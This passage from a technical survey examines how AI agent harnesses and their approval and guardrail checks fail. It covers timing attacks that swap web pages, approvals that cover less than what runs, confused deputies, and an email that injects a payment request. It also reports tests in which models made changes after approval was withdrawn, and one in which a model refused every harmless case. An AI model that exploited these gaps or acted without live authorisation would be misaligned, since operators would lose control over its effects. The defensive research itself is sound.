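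A web page's owner can use scripts to control when the page changes. Against an unprotected agent, the owner can make the change at almost any point during ten seconds of planning. The final check makes this much harder, because the owner has to guess when planning will end. Jiang and colleagues show that if the planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length *L*, and the remaining window has a shorter length *w*, the best guess succeeds with probability *w/L*. In their set-up, planning took between 10 and 15 seconds, so a window of 0.13 seconds gives 2.6%. The attack succeeded less often in practice, in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page always changed after 13 seconds and in 3 of 1,000 when the moment was random.

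Jiang and colleagues call exploitation impractical at these rates. That may be true for an attacker with one target and one attempt. But if a thousand such agents visit a page, the attacker could expect two or three successes, which might be enough if each one completes a purchase. The estimate also assumes that the page gets no sign of when the agent is about to act. Dean and Hu's defence failed because the attacker found such a sign, so this assumption should be tested separately.

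### Actions that start before the verdict

A harness can also let an action go ahead while a check is still running, usually to save time. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, a guardrail is a check on the agent's input or output. According to the kit's JavaScript documentation, input guardrails run in parallel with the model by default, and the model may already have run tools by the time a guardrail detects a problem. Suppose the guardrail needs two seconds to detect a malicious request, and the model calls a tool that sends an email within the first second. The guardrail correctly stops the run, but only after the email has been sent.

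Developers can change one setting to make the model wait for the guardrail. OpenAI recommends waiting when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and the default parallel mode when speed matters more. This advice is reasonable for an agent that only answers questions, since the worst result is a wasted model call. For an agent whose tools have lasting effects, waiting should be the default.

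Waiting for a check's verdict helps only if a missing verdict blocks the action. In October 2025 documentation for a separate guardrails library, OpenAI explains that when a guardrail crashes, the run continues by default as if the guardrail had found no problem. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", although Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require the opposite. A stricter mode raises an error when a guardrail crashes.

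### Stop signals that stop only part of a run

Approvals can leave a different kind of gap when a model asks for several tool calls in one reply, because many harnesses run those calls at the same time. Suppose one call refunds a customer and needs a person's approval, while another emails the customer that the money is on its way and needs none. The email may go out before anyone has approved the refund. OpenAI's guide says that when a call needs approval, "the run pauses until you approve or reject it", which a developer could easily take to mean that the email will wait too.

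Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this in six open-source frameworks for building agents. The tests used small fixed programs with no language model, so the results depend only on the framework. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the call that needed approval waited, but another action in the same step ran during the pause. Rejecting the request afterwards couldn't undo that other action. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for a person's input only after the tool has run, so it has no such pause to test.

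| Framework | Another action ran during an approval pause | Earlier action ran again after approval | Cancelled tool still took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | No approval beforehand | No result | Yes |

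LangGraph repeats actions because it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning when the person answers. If the step took a payment before asking for approval, it takes the payment again. Whether cancelling a run stops a tool depends on how the tool runs. In the five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread finished its work after the harness had reported the run as cancelled. In three of them, a tool written in Python's asynchronous style stopped properly. A developer who presses "stop" can't easily tell which kind is running.

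Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. In these workflows, the pause blocked only actions in later steps. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request ran before the person had answered, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

Khan tested whether real models produce the risky combination by giving four models three tasks likely to elicit it. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an important action took effect during the pause. The rate ranged from 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o to none with a DeepSeek model. Khan's test program put the approval request on one branch and the important action on another, so the action went ahead every time the model requested it together with another call. The 215 figure therefore measures how often the models combined calls, not whether an approval attached directly to a tool fails to hold that tool back.

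How often this happens in ordinary use depends on the task. On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, the models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. On tasks that Khan wrote to include two independent changes, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, but none describes an action that ran while someone was deciding whether to approve another.

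### Closing the gap

One fix is to use a reference that can't be switched to a different object after the check. A program that opens a file and then checks the descriptor will write to the file it checked, even if the file's name now points to a different file. Browser agents get similar protection when they refer to a button by its identity instead of its position. This keeps the action on the same object, but the object's state can still change after the check. Someone could edit the open file, or the price could go up before the agent clicks "buy". Garfinkel found another gap in programs with several threads. While one thread's request is waiting, another thread can close the file and reuse its descriptor number for something else.

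If someone might alter a request after the check, the checker can keep a copy and pass that on. Janus eventually did this by moving arguments into kernel memory, where the program couldn't reach them, and having the kernel read them from there. A harness can do the same by executing the stored tool call it checked instead of rebuilding the call from text that may have changed. But a copy doesn't prevent changes to what the request refers to. After the checker approves a command to delete the "build" folder, someone can still add files to the folder before the command runs.

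Combining the check and the use in one operation deals with both problems. Watson recommends placing security checks inside the kernel, at the point where it uses the object, with a lock that prevents changes until the operation is finished. Linux and several other systems now have frameworks for such checks. For the web, Jiang and colleagues propose that an agent send the browser an action with a condition, such as that the button is still the same one. The browser would act only if the condition held at that moment. They also suggest letting an agent briefly freeze part of a page while it clicks.

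Whatever carries out the action must support such operations. No browser offers a general version of them yet, and a browser could guarantee only what the page displays, so a dishonest shop could still show $500 and charge $700. A spending limit that the bank enforces would be safer, because the bank makes the payment and can compare the actual amount with the limit as it does so.

To keep actions from starting too early, the harness has to hold everything that could take effect before the verdict arrives. Khan argues that a framework that runs several actions at once, and lets an approval pause only its own branch, can only make the other actions wait, let some of them take effect during the pause, or send every action through a separate gate that tracks pending decisions. Khan built such a gate, SoundGate, and in the same 1,200 runs no action got past it during a pause. It added about a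 millisecond to each change the agent made. The result holds only for actions that go through the gate, so if a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool's actions would not be held.

Waiting for a slow check makes this problem worse, because the state of the world can change in the meantime. The kernel can hold a lock for a few microseconds, but it can't reasonably freeze a file system for the seconds a language model needs or the minutes a person may take to approve a request. A slow check therefore needs a fast one after it. The model or person decides whether the action is acceptable and on what conditions, such as a particular file version or a maximum price, and the component that carries out the action confirms those conditions as it acts.

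## Does an approval cover the action that runs?

The component that runs an action can check an approval's conditions only if they were recorded, and harnesses often record too little. An approval may name a program but not its arguments, or a script but not its contents. If the arguments or contents then change, the harness still treats the action as approved.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about such failures in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. The vendors have fixed all 17 flaws. In five of them, something changed between the approval and the action. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the product executed.

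### Seventeen fixed flaws

One of the five cases involved scripts in OpenClaw. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), someone could get approval for the command `sh ./script.sh`, rewrite the script, and then run it. The approval still matched because the command's text hadn't changed. Cursor had a similar flaw with tool servers. Check Point Research found that it tied approval to the name of a server's entry in the project's settings, so a colleague could replace the command under that name and Cursor would run the new one without a new approval. In another OpenClaw case, an approved action waiting in a queue still ran after the owner tightened the policy.

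In some of the twelve, the approver was not shown exactly what would run. NIST's *CVE-2025-54133 Detail* records that Cursor's dialog for installing a tool server showed the command but left out its arguments. Arguments often determine what a program does, so a user could read everything on the screen and still approve something harmful. OSV's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* reports that in OpenClaw, an extra space at the end of a program's name could make the system run a different program from the one the approver saw.

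Other approvals were too broad. OpenClaw applied an approval for a command in one folder to the same command in another, so an approved `rm -r build` could have deleted a different project's files. Claude Code could install a plugin from a branch that had the same name as the reviewed version, and so run code that nobody had reviewed.

The vendors classified four of the five flaws involving a change as time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaws, and none of the other twelve. A defence that only closes the gap between check and use would therefore miss most of this collection. The proportions are weak evidence about agents in general, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw. Santos-Grueiro also left out several kinds of flaw, including errors in parsing commands and actions that ran without approval.

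OpenClaw published more advisories of this kind in July 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) describes an approval screen that shortened very long commands, so a person could approve a command after seeing only its harmless beginning, and the hidden part would also run. GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026) reports that OpenClaw approved one set of arguments, then built a different set when it ran the command.

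### What an approval names

Current products attach approvals to different things. LangChain's `interrupt()` function and ChatGPT Actions tie an approval to the tool rather than the literal command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Santos-Grueiro examined how several harnesses use an approval after receiving it. LangChain's approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by their order, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks whether the approval is still valid when the tool runs. OpenAI's software kit for building agents looks up the decision at that point, using the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. This ensures that the arguments match those approved, though the facts behind the approval may have changed.

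An approval may not cover everything a command does, even when the command matches it exactly. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) gave Claude Code permission to run one precise command, `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves the prepared changes to the project's history. The project contained a Git hook that added every changed file to the prepared changes before each commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit to a scratch file, which nothing in the permission's text indicated would happen. No attacker was involved, but Wang had built the project to produce this situation, so the rate isn't an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

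Wang also designed a signed token that records who approved an action, the agent and session it was approved for, and the approved tool, arguments, scope and expiry. When Wang replayed the nine runs, the token would have blocked only one, because the agent had added another command to the approved one. In the other eight, every recorded field matched, and the extra file came from what the command did after it started.

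One remedy is to approve the result instead of the command. In a coding experiment described below, Santos-Grueiro's approvals identified the exact commit to publish by the fingerprint that Git computes from its contents. An extra file would change the fingerprint, so the approval would no longer match. This works when the result exists before it affects anyone else, as with code awaiting publication, but not for a command that deletes files, which has no intermediate result to approve.

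### Five conditions at the moment of commit

Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule called commit-time authorization (CTA). An effect commits when it becomes durable, for example when a database saves a change, and the component that makes it durable is the sink. Under CTA, the sink may apply an effect only if at least one complete, current justification authorises that exact effect at that moment. A justification can have five parts:

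- **A live grant.** Someone with the authority to approve the effect has done so and hasn't withdrawn the approval.
- **Current premises.** The facts that the approval relied on still hold, such as the version of a document or the contents of a script.
- **Finished dependencies.** Any step that had to come first is complete, such as another agent's part of the job.
- **A binding to the exact effect.** The request has the target, operation and content that the approval covers.
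- **An eligible path.** The route by which the request arrived is still permitted. For example, nobody has cancelled the branch of work that produced it.

Every policy must require the grant and the binding. The other three are optional, because some effects have no premises or earlier steps worth checking.

Different parties may be in charge of these facts. An approval service records grants, a ticket system tracks versions, and the software coordinating several agents records which of them have finished. Each party signs its own claim. Let *c* be the exact effect and *J* a justification made up of a grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, a binding *b* and a path *e*. Then:

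*Valid(J, c)* = *Shape(J)* and *Trusted(J)* and *Coherent(J)* and *Live(g, c)* and *Current(P)* and *Ready(O)* and *Bound(b, c)* and *Eligible(e)*

The last five terms are the conditions in the list, evaluated against the state of the services at commit. *Shape* means that *J* has every claim the policy requires, exactly once. *Trusted* means that each claim comes from a party entitled to make it. *Coherent* means that all the claims belong to the same justification. If *C* is the set of justifications presented with the request, the rule is:

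*CTA(c, C)* = there is some *J* in *C* for which *Valid(J, c)* holds

One valid justification is enough, so an expired approval doesn't matter if another approval covers the same effect. But that one justification must satisfy every condition by itself.

### An approval that nobody gave

Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to show why this matters. A manager approves closing the ticket at version 7 (approval 3) because the customer has written that the problem is solved. The customer then writes that the problem has returned, which makes the ticket version 8. The manager approves closing it anyway (approval 4), but later has second thoughts and revokes approval 4, and nobody remembers to revoke approval 3.

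| Approval | Ticket version when given | Is the approval still live? | Is that version still current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 8 | No | Yes |

An agent now asks to close the ticket. A slot-by-slot check requires a live approval and a claim naming the current version, but tests for each separately. Approval 3 meets the first requirement and the claim issued with approval 4 meets the second, so the check allows the change, although no live approval covers the ticket as it now stands. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, so checking signatures wouldn't help.

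Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. The faulty check requires only that each condition be met by some justification, while CTA requires a single justification that meets every condition. *Coherent* enforces CTA's requirement by making each claim carry the identifier of its justification. The mixed evidence then fails because its claims carry different identifiers. Approval 3 fails by itself because its version is out of date, and approval 4 fails because the manager revoked it. If the manager had not revoked approval 4, its complete justification would have passed.

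Some systems can avoid the problem more simply by recording the ticket's version in the approval itself, so there is only one claim to check. The identifiers are needed when the service that records approvals doesn't also track the facts those approvals depend on.

None of the 17 advisories involved pooled evidence. It occurred only in tests that Santos-Grueiro built to produce it, including a LangChain test in which removing the identifier check let the mixed evidence through. Real failures therefore support requiring a live grant and an exact binding much more strongly than they support requiring coherence, though coherence takes little work to add.

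CTA also depends a good deal on whoever writes the policy. Santos-Grueiro compared the vendors' 17 fixes with the rule and found that in 14 cases every CTA policy would require the missing fact. In the other three, including the rewritten script, the policy's author would have had to list the fact as a premise. A policy whose author never thought of a script changing after approval would still have the flaw.

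Making an approval depend on too many facts causes needless refusals. In one set of LangChain tests, each approval depended on the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval. This caused four refusals with one model and three with each of the other four. In a separate test, tying claims to a counter for the whole service led to refusals in all nine harmless cases, while limiting claims to the facts relevant to the action's effect allowed all nine.

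### When the approval disappears during a task

A model can stop on its own if it detects that an approval has been withdrawn. To measure how often this happens, Santos-Grueiro gave agents 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a local service. The agents' instructions permitted the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the test program withdrew the approval or changed another fact the authorisation depended on. Some agents got no signal of this, some got a notice with the result of their preparatory step, and others had a tool for checking the current status.

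The table shows how many runs completed the task through an unauthorised change when the sink had no protection.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

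Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests as possible cyber misuse.

Some of the failures without a signal were unavoidable, because in 22 of the 36 cases none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change. In the other 14, rereading the record would have revealed it, but GPT still made 8 unauthorised changes, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable made 6 in the 11 cases its provider answered.

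Notices worked well if they arrived in time. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12, and Qwen in none.

In another experiment, each model received a record stating whether the authorisation was still valid and had to commit or abort without checking further. Even with this explicit warning, Qwen committed in 207 of the 215 cases marked invalid. GPT committed in only 4, but it avoided the rest by refusing too much, as it also aborted all 54 harmless cases, saying that it needed to check again.

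### Success without permission

Ordinary benchmarks can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an existing benchmark for agents, and added an approval that the test program withdrew immediately before the agent's first change. Across the five models, 13 runs made unauthorised changes, and the official scorer gave all of them full credit because it compares only the final contents of the shop's database, which are the same with or without permission. The models could not have noticed the late withdrawal, so the finding is about the scoring, not their judgement. When they were notified of a withdrawal, none made the change.

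The coding experiment had a similar result. Agents running on OpenHands had to fix old bugs in Requests, a Python library, test the code and publish it to production. In some runs, the release service withdrew permission after the agent had read the approval but before it published. When the sink checked only whether the code and its target were the expected ones, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still published to production in all 12 of their runs with a withdrawn approval, and the code passed its tests each time.

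With a sink that also checked the approval, the same three models published in all 12 runs with a valid approval and in none after a withdrawal. When the withdrawal was unannounced, the sink's refusal revealed it, and in 11 of 12 runs the models then published to a separate test site they were still allowed to use. The release instructions had told them to do this, so the result shows that an agent can follow a prepared alternative, but not that it will find one itself. Qwen and Gemma seldom reached the publication step.

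The protected sinks in these studies allowed no unauthorised changes, but this result was guaranteed because the sink and the test applied the same rule. What the agents did after a refusal is more informative. In the 18-task study, 42 protected cases had an authorised way forward, such as obtaining a fresh version of a fact. GPT completed 30 of these, Fable 29, Gemma 27, Sonnet 16 and Qwen 9.

### When another service holds the approval

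Santos-Grueiro implemented the rule in a program called COMMITGATE, which runs in front of the sink. It verifies the signed claims and selects one complete justification. Its verdict is provisional because the facts may change before the write, so the sink checks again as part of the write. A sink that performs all the checks itself is equally safe, so COMMITGATE mainly saves developers from writing the same selection logic for every service.

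The second check is simple when one service holds both the approval and the ticket, because it can lock both while it writes, but a ticket service can't lock an approval that another service keeps. For that case, COMMITGATE uses a reservation, a short-lived permission that the approval service issues for one exact change. The reservation identifies the approval and the ticket's version, and includes an expiry time and a one-time code. The ticket service checks the reservation and uses it up in the same operation that changes the ticket.

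Santos-Grueiro compared this with two simpler designs, running each combination 15 times. Every run of a combination had the same outcome.

| Situation | Check only the ticket's version | Recheck both services, then write | COMMITGATE with a reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| Approval withdrawn before the recheck | Applied without authority | Refused | Refused |
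| Approval withdrawn after the recheck | Applied without authority | Applied without authority | Refused |
| A second approval was still valid | Applied | Applied | Applied |

In all of these tests, the withdrawal came before the approval service had issued the reservation. If it comes afterwards, the reservation still works until it expires. In a separate test with a simulated clock, the service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12. The owner withdrew the approval at tick 11, but the sink would still accept the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13. More generally, if a reservation lasts for a time *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of a common time, the change can happen up to *τ* + 2*ε* after issue. With a ten-second reservation, a change could go through several seconds after a manager had withdrawn the approval.

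Shorter reservations reduce this exposure but may expire before the agent's software can use them. When sixteen workers shared one client program, the median delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, and almost no changes were completed within a 100-millisecond limit. When each worker had its own program and targeted a different ticket, more than 95% of changes met that limit, and almost all met a 300-millisecond limit. A reservation lasting a fraction of a second therefore seems practical when the services are close together, as they were in these tests. If a withdrawal has to take effect at once, the approval service must be able to cancel reservations, or the two services must commit together.

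A longer expiry time doesn't help when workers compete for the same ticket. When sixteen workers held reservations for one ticket, only one change succeeded, because it advanced the version and made the other fifteen reservations obsolete.

Compared with a program that made the same decisions directly, COMMITGATE added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical initial check and, on average, less than a millisecond to the whole process, which took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Both programs used reservations, so the comparison doesn't show how much time reservations would add to a system without them. Still, the whole process takes far less time than one step of model reasoning, which takes seconds.

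### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that every change made by a CTA sink has a complete, valid justification at the moment of commit. Another proof establishes that a reservation works only once and only for the exact effect it names. These results depend on several assumptions:

- Every protected effect goes through the sink.
- The final check and the write are one indivisible step.
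- The policy lists every fact that matters to the authorisation.
- For reservations, the services' clocks differ by no more than a known amount.

The proof about the ticket example also assumes that the services issue claims honestly and never reuse an identifier, and that each justification names the version that was current when the approver gave the approval. Santos-Grueiro shows that these assumptions are necessary. For example, if a service attaches version 8 to approval 3, the sink will accept a change that nobody approved for version 8.

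The cross-service prototypes don't fully meet these requirements. In the comparison above, the justification used the version the agent had observed. The test set-up kept this the same as the approved version, but in ordinary use an agent might read a ticket after it had changed and pair an old approval with a new version. The proofs also apply to a mathematical model rather than the services' Python code, and they don't cover crashes or policy changes.

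The assumption that the policy lists every relevant fact is probably the hardest to satisfy. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) proposes a rival check at the moment of commit and tests it on an attack suite written for another system. The check allowed all 700 legitimate cases and correctly handled every kind of change that it represented. It still permitted invalid effects on 25% of the full attack suite, because the suite included requirements that the check didn't represent. The paper also reports a 44.5% failure rate for its reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's design. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and sink, which makes that figure a weak basis for ranking the two designs. The figure still fits the broader finding that a check at commit can enforce only the requirements it has been given.

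### When nobody knows whether the action happened

CTA determines whether an effect is allowed, but the agent also has to know whether it happened. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one reimbursement email with a fixed sender, recipient and attachment. The email provider may send the message and then lose the connection before confirming it. If the agent tries again, the recipient may get two emails from one approval.

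AID-Guard checks the request at three points. At the first, it ties the evaluated action to a single authorisation record and the current session. At the second, it reserves one use of the approval, uses up any confirmation the user gave, and issues a token for that exact request. At the third, the component that holds the email account's password claims the token, so nothing else can use it. AID-Guard rechecks the current facts at each point instead of relying on the previous verdict. Just before the email is sent, it compares the request with the approved one a final time and requires the provider to enforce any condition on the provider's own data, such as a document's version.

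If the provider's reply is lost, the approval still counts as used. AID-Guard allows a replacement only after confirming that the original request had no effect and that the provider will reject it if it arrives late.

Tong and colleagues altered one element at a time in 13 live tests, and none of the alterations led to an unauthorised effect. They also submitted 44 attacks directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent, and 44 matching legitimate requests. AID-Guard blocked all the attacks and allowed all the legitimate requests.

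The results were less favourable when models wrote the requests. On 48 ordinary tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 without AID-Guard and 20 with it, and Qwen3 Max fell from 42 to 25. Most of the additional failures came from calls to a permitted tool with arguments that differed from the approved ones. The approved arguments came from the benchmark's own solutions, so an agent could fail by doing the task in another reasonable way. In a later set of runs, a looser policy that fixed the type of each argument and allowed three uses raised the number of completed tasks from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen. No attack in those runs succeeded under any of the policies. An approval that covers one exact action is safer in principle, but a person would have to give many more approvals.

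AID-Guard was also slower than COMMITGATE. The median successful request took 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 for COMMITGATE, mostly because of repeated checks and writes to disk in an unoptimised prototype.

### Services that the operator doesn't control

These designs work best when the operator can put a check inside the sink. Santos-Grueiro ran the ticket and release services, and so could make the approval check part of the write. A company that uses an outside bank or email provider can't do this. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with shared budgets. If two agents each check a team's remaining budget, both may find enough money and together spend more than the limit. Whether such a decision stays valid until the effect commits depends on how the provider handles simultaneous requests.

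Some providers offer features that solve part of the problem. A provider may accept a change only if the record is still at a stated version. It may also accept an idempotency key, a label that identifies repeated requests as the same one. Tong and colleagues tested their recovery method with Stripe, a payment company, and Resend, an email service. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled an original payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it and accepted one replacement. In 30 more, the researchers sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time, and the cancellation prevailed each time. These results are encouraging but don't establish what Stripe would do under every timing. Resend stores its keys for only 24 hours, so it doesn't protect against duplicates after that.

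None of these features lets the provider check whether the operator's approval still stands. The operator's last chance to enforce a withdrawal is in the program that holds the provider's password or key and sends the request. AID-Guard can check the approval there and record the submission in one operation, so a withdrawal stops the request only if it comes before that operation. The remaining gap is the time the request takes to reach the provider and take effect. This is usually short compared with the minutes or hours that may pass between a person's approval and the agent's action, but a scheduled email or a slow bank transfer could make it longer.

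If a provider offers neither an atomic check nor reliable protection against duplicates, AID-Guard can still send a request once. If the outcome is unclear, it won't retry or replace the request. Someone may then have to check by hand whether the action went through, which is inconvenient but better than risking a duplicate, such as paying a bill twice.

The objection also matters less for the most common failures in the advisories. In 12 of the 17, nothing changed after the approval, so an atomic check at the provider would have made no difference. The operator can prevent such failures by showing the approver the whole action, recording all of it, and comparing that record with the request before sending it.

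## Whose authority does the agent use when it acts?

A check can run at the right moment, on the exact action the agent is about to take, and still test the wrong thing. Most checks test whether the program making a request is authorized to make it. An agent usually is, because the harness runs with the credentials of its user or operator. The check can therefore pass even when the target of the action came from someone without that authority.

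### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used. It kept these records in STAT, a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory.

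SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing records. A customer learned the file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system checked the right file before the write and correctly found that the compiler was allowed to write to it. Limiting the compiler's permission to STAT would have saved the billing records, but a customer could still have named STAT and destroyed the statistics. The compiler had to be able to write to STAT, so no check on the compiler's own rights could have blocked that write.

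Hardy also considers putting a check inside the compiler. A ban on output to other directories would block useful work. Programmers couldn't have banned output to SYSX when they wrote the code, because the name didn't exist yet. Somebody with proper access to SYSX might also want output there. A ban on BILL would protect only that file and would need updating whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code for debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. To foresee the accident, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

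According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which to use. UT Austin's lecture slides *25 Confused Deputy* attribute the accident to too much ambient authority. Authority is ambient when a program can use it by making a request without specifying which right it relies on or whom it is acting for.

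### Joining the name to the right

Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to "switch hats" so it could open a file explicitly on the customer's authority. A request to open BILL would then have failed. But some programs needed more than two hats, and things other than files needed protection too. The rules for opening a file already took fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write down.

Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify an object and give the holder the right to use it. In this design, the company gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer passes the compiler another for the output file instead of typing a name. The compiler uses each capability for its intended purpose. A customer who has no capability for BILL can't pass one to the compiler, so they can't start the attack.

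Unix file descriptors work similarly. If the customer's own program opens the output file, the operating system checks the customer's rights at that point. The program then passes the descriptor to the compiler, which never handles a file name.

Capabilities have limits, though. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, argues that they rule out the confused deputy in a single step but not necessarily along a chain of steps. A program that has collected capabilities from several people can still use one person's capability on another person's job. Gallo would have each step carry the authority of the request that caused it. If *Cᵢ* is the set of permissions at step *i*, then:

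*Cᵢ₊₁* ⊆ *Cᵢ*

Permissions can only shrink along the chain, so no later step can use a permission that the original request lacked. This requires unforgeable evidence linking each step to the one before, and Gallo leaves constructing that evidence to other work. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) also assumes that the programs in the chain have no authority of their own outside it. Most harnesses don't meet that assumption because they start with the user's full credentials.

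### Two masters in one context

Hegelich and colleagues apply Hardy's account of a program with two masters to coding harnesses. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever document or tool description the agent retrieved last. The harness uses the same credentials whichever of them prompted the call.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user had only authorised reading. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential. The service can verify the caller's identity but can't trace the request back to the email.

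The model is unlikely to make up for this reliably. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train models to question whether a person has the authority to give an instruction.

Gallo defines the problem formally. Let *U* be the requester, *D* the deputy, *Priv(x)* the permissions of *x*, and *(o, r)* the right to perform operation *o* on resource *r*. A confused deputy occurs when all of the following hold:

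- *(o, r)* ∉ *Priv(U)*
- *(o, r)* ∈ *Priv(D)*
- *U* sends *D* a request.
- As a consequence, *D* performs *o* on *r*.

Hardy's customer is *U*, the compiler is *D*, and the right is permission to write to BILL. With an agent, the answer can depend on who counts as *U*. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) takes *U* to be the authenticated user. In its example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database but the agent does, so the agent is a confused deputy if it answers. Running the query with the employee's permissions would prevent this.

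That solution doesn't help with the invoice email, because the user is allowed to pay bills. Siu and colleagues classify such cases as prompt injection instead, though these cases fit Gallo's definition if *U* is the stranger who wrote the text. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term in roughly this broader sense.

An agent can also misuse the user's rights without a stranger's involvement. Siu and colleagues imagine a cooking assistant that has to order ingredients and also adds a frying pan to the basket because the recipe recommends a brand. The user has the right to buy a frying pan, so a check has to compare the purchase with what the user asked for to catch the mistake. Catching the invoice payment instead requires knowing where the request came from.

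### Frameworks that check the tool but not the target

Common software for building agents often has neither kind of information when it runs a tool. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. The audit looked for any default check on a call's actual values after the model requests the call and before it takes effect.

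LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all control which tools an agent can use. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the requested tool by name, and LangChain usually also checks that the arguments have the right form. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions, and the account key can impose further limits. By default, none of them checks whether a particular account should receive a particular payment, so a correctly formatted account number passes no matter whose it is.

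Mellafe Zuvic sent LangChain a fixed tool call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. The call stood in for the output of a manipulated model. LangChain ran it, and the account changed on a simulated payment system. A similar demonstration worked on LlamaIndex. The finding about Stripe's toolkit comes only from reading its code, and Stripe's own servers may do more checking. Developers can also add approvals or checks to these frameworks, so the results describe their default behavior.

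In a related test of 27 models, cheap models of the kind companies use for high-volume work attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models.

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's proposed fix, checks each call against rules the operator has written. It allows a call only if the tool is on a list, restricted arguments such as account numbers have approved values, and any payment stays under a ceiling. ScopeGate blocked the payout that LangChain had run. It also blocked 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that received the reasons for each refusal and adapted. It allowed all ten harmless calls in the main control test. The prepared attacks had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number" because the comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it.

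The list of approved values must come from outside the model, or an attacker who controls the model's output could add an account to it. ScopeGate suits a business that pays a few known accounts, but not a person who wants to pay somebody new. An operator with several merchants would also need a separate list for each, since a shared list could let one merchant's request send money to another's account.

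### CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) doesn't need a list of approved targets because it tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the chat, and writes a short program to fetch the chat messages, extract the address and send the message.
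2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the chat messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract the address.
3. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record its sources and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

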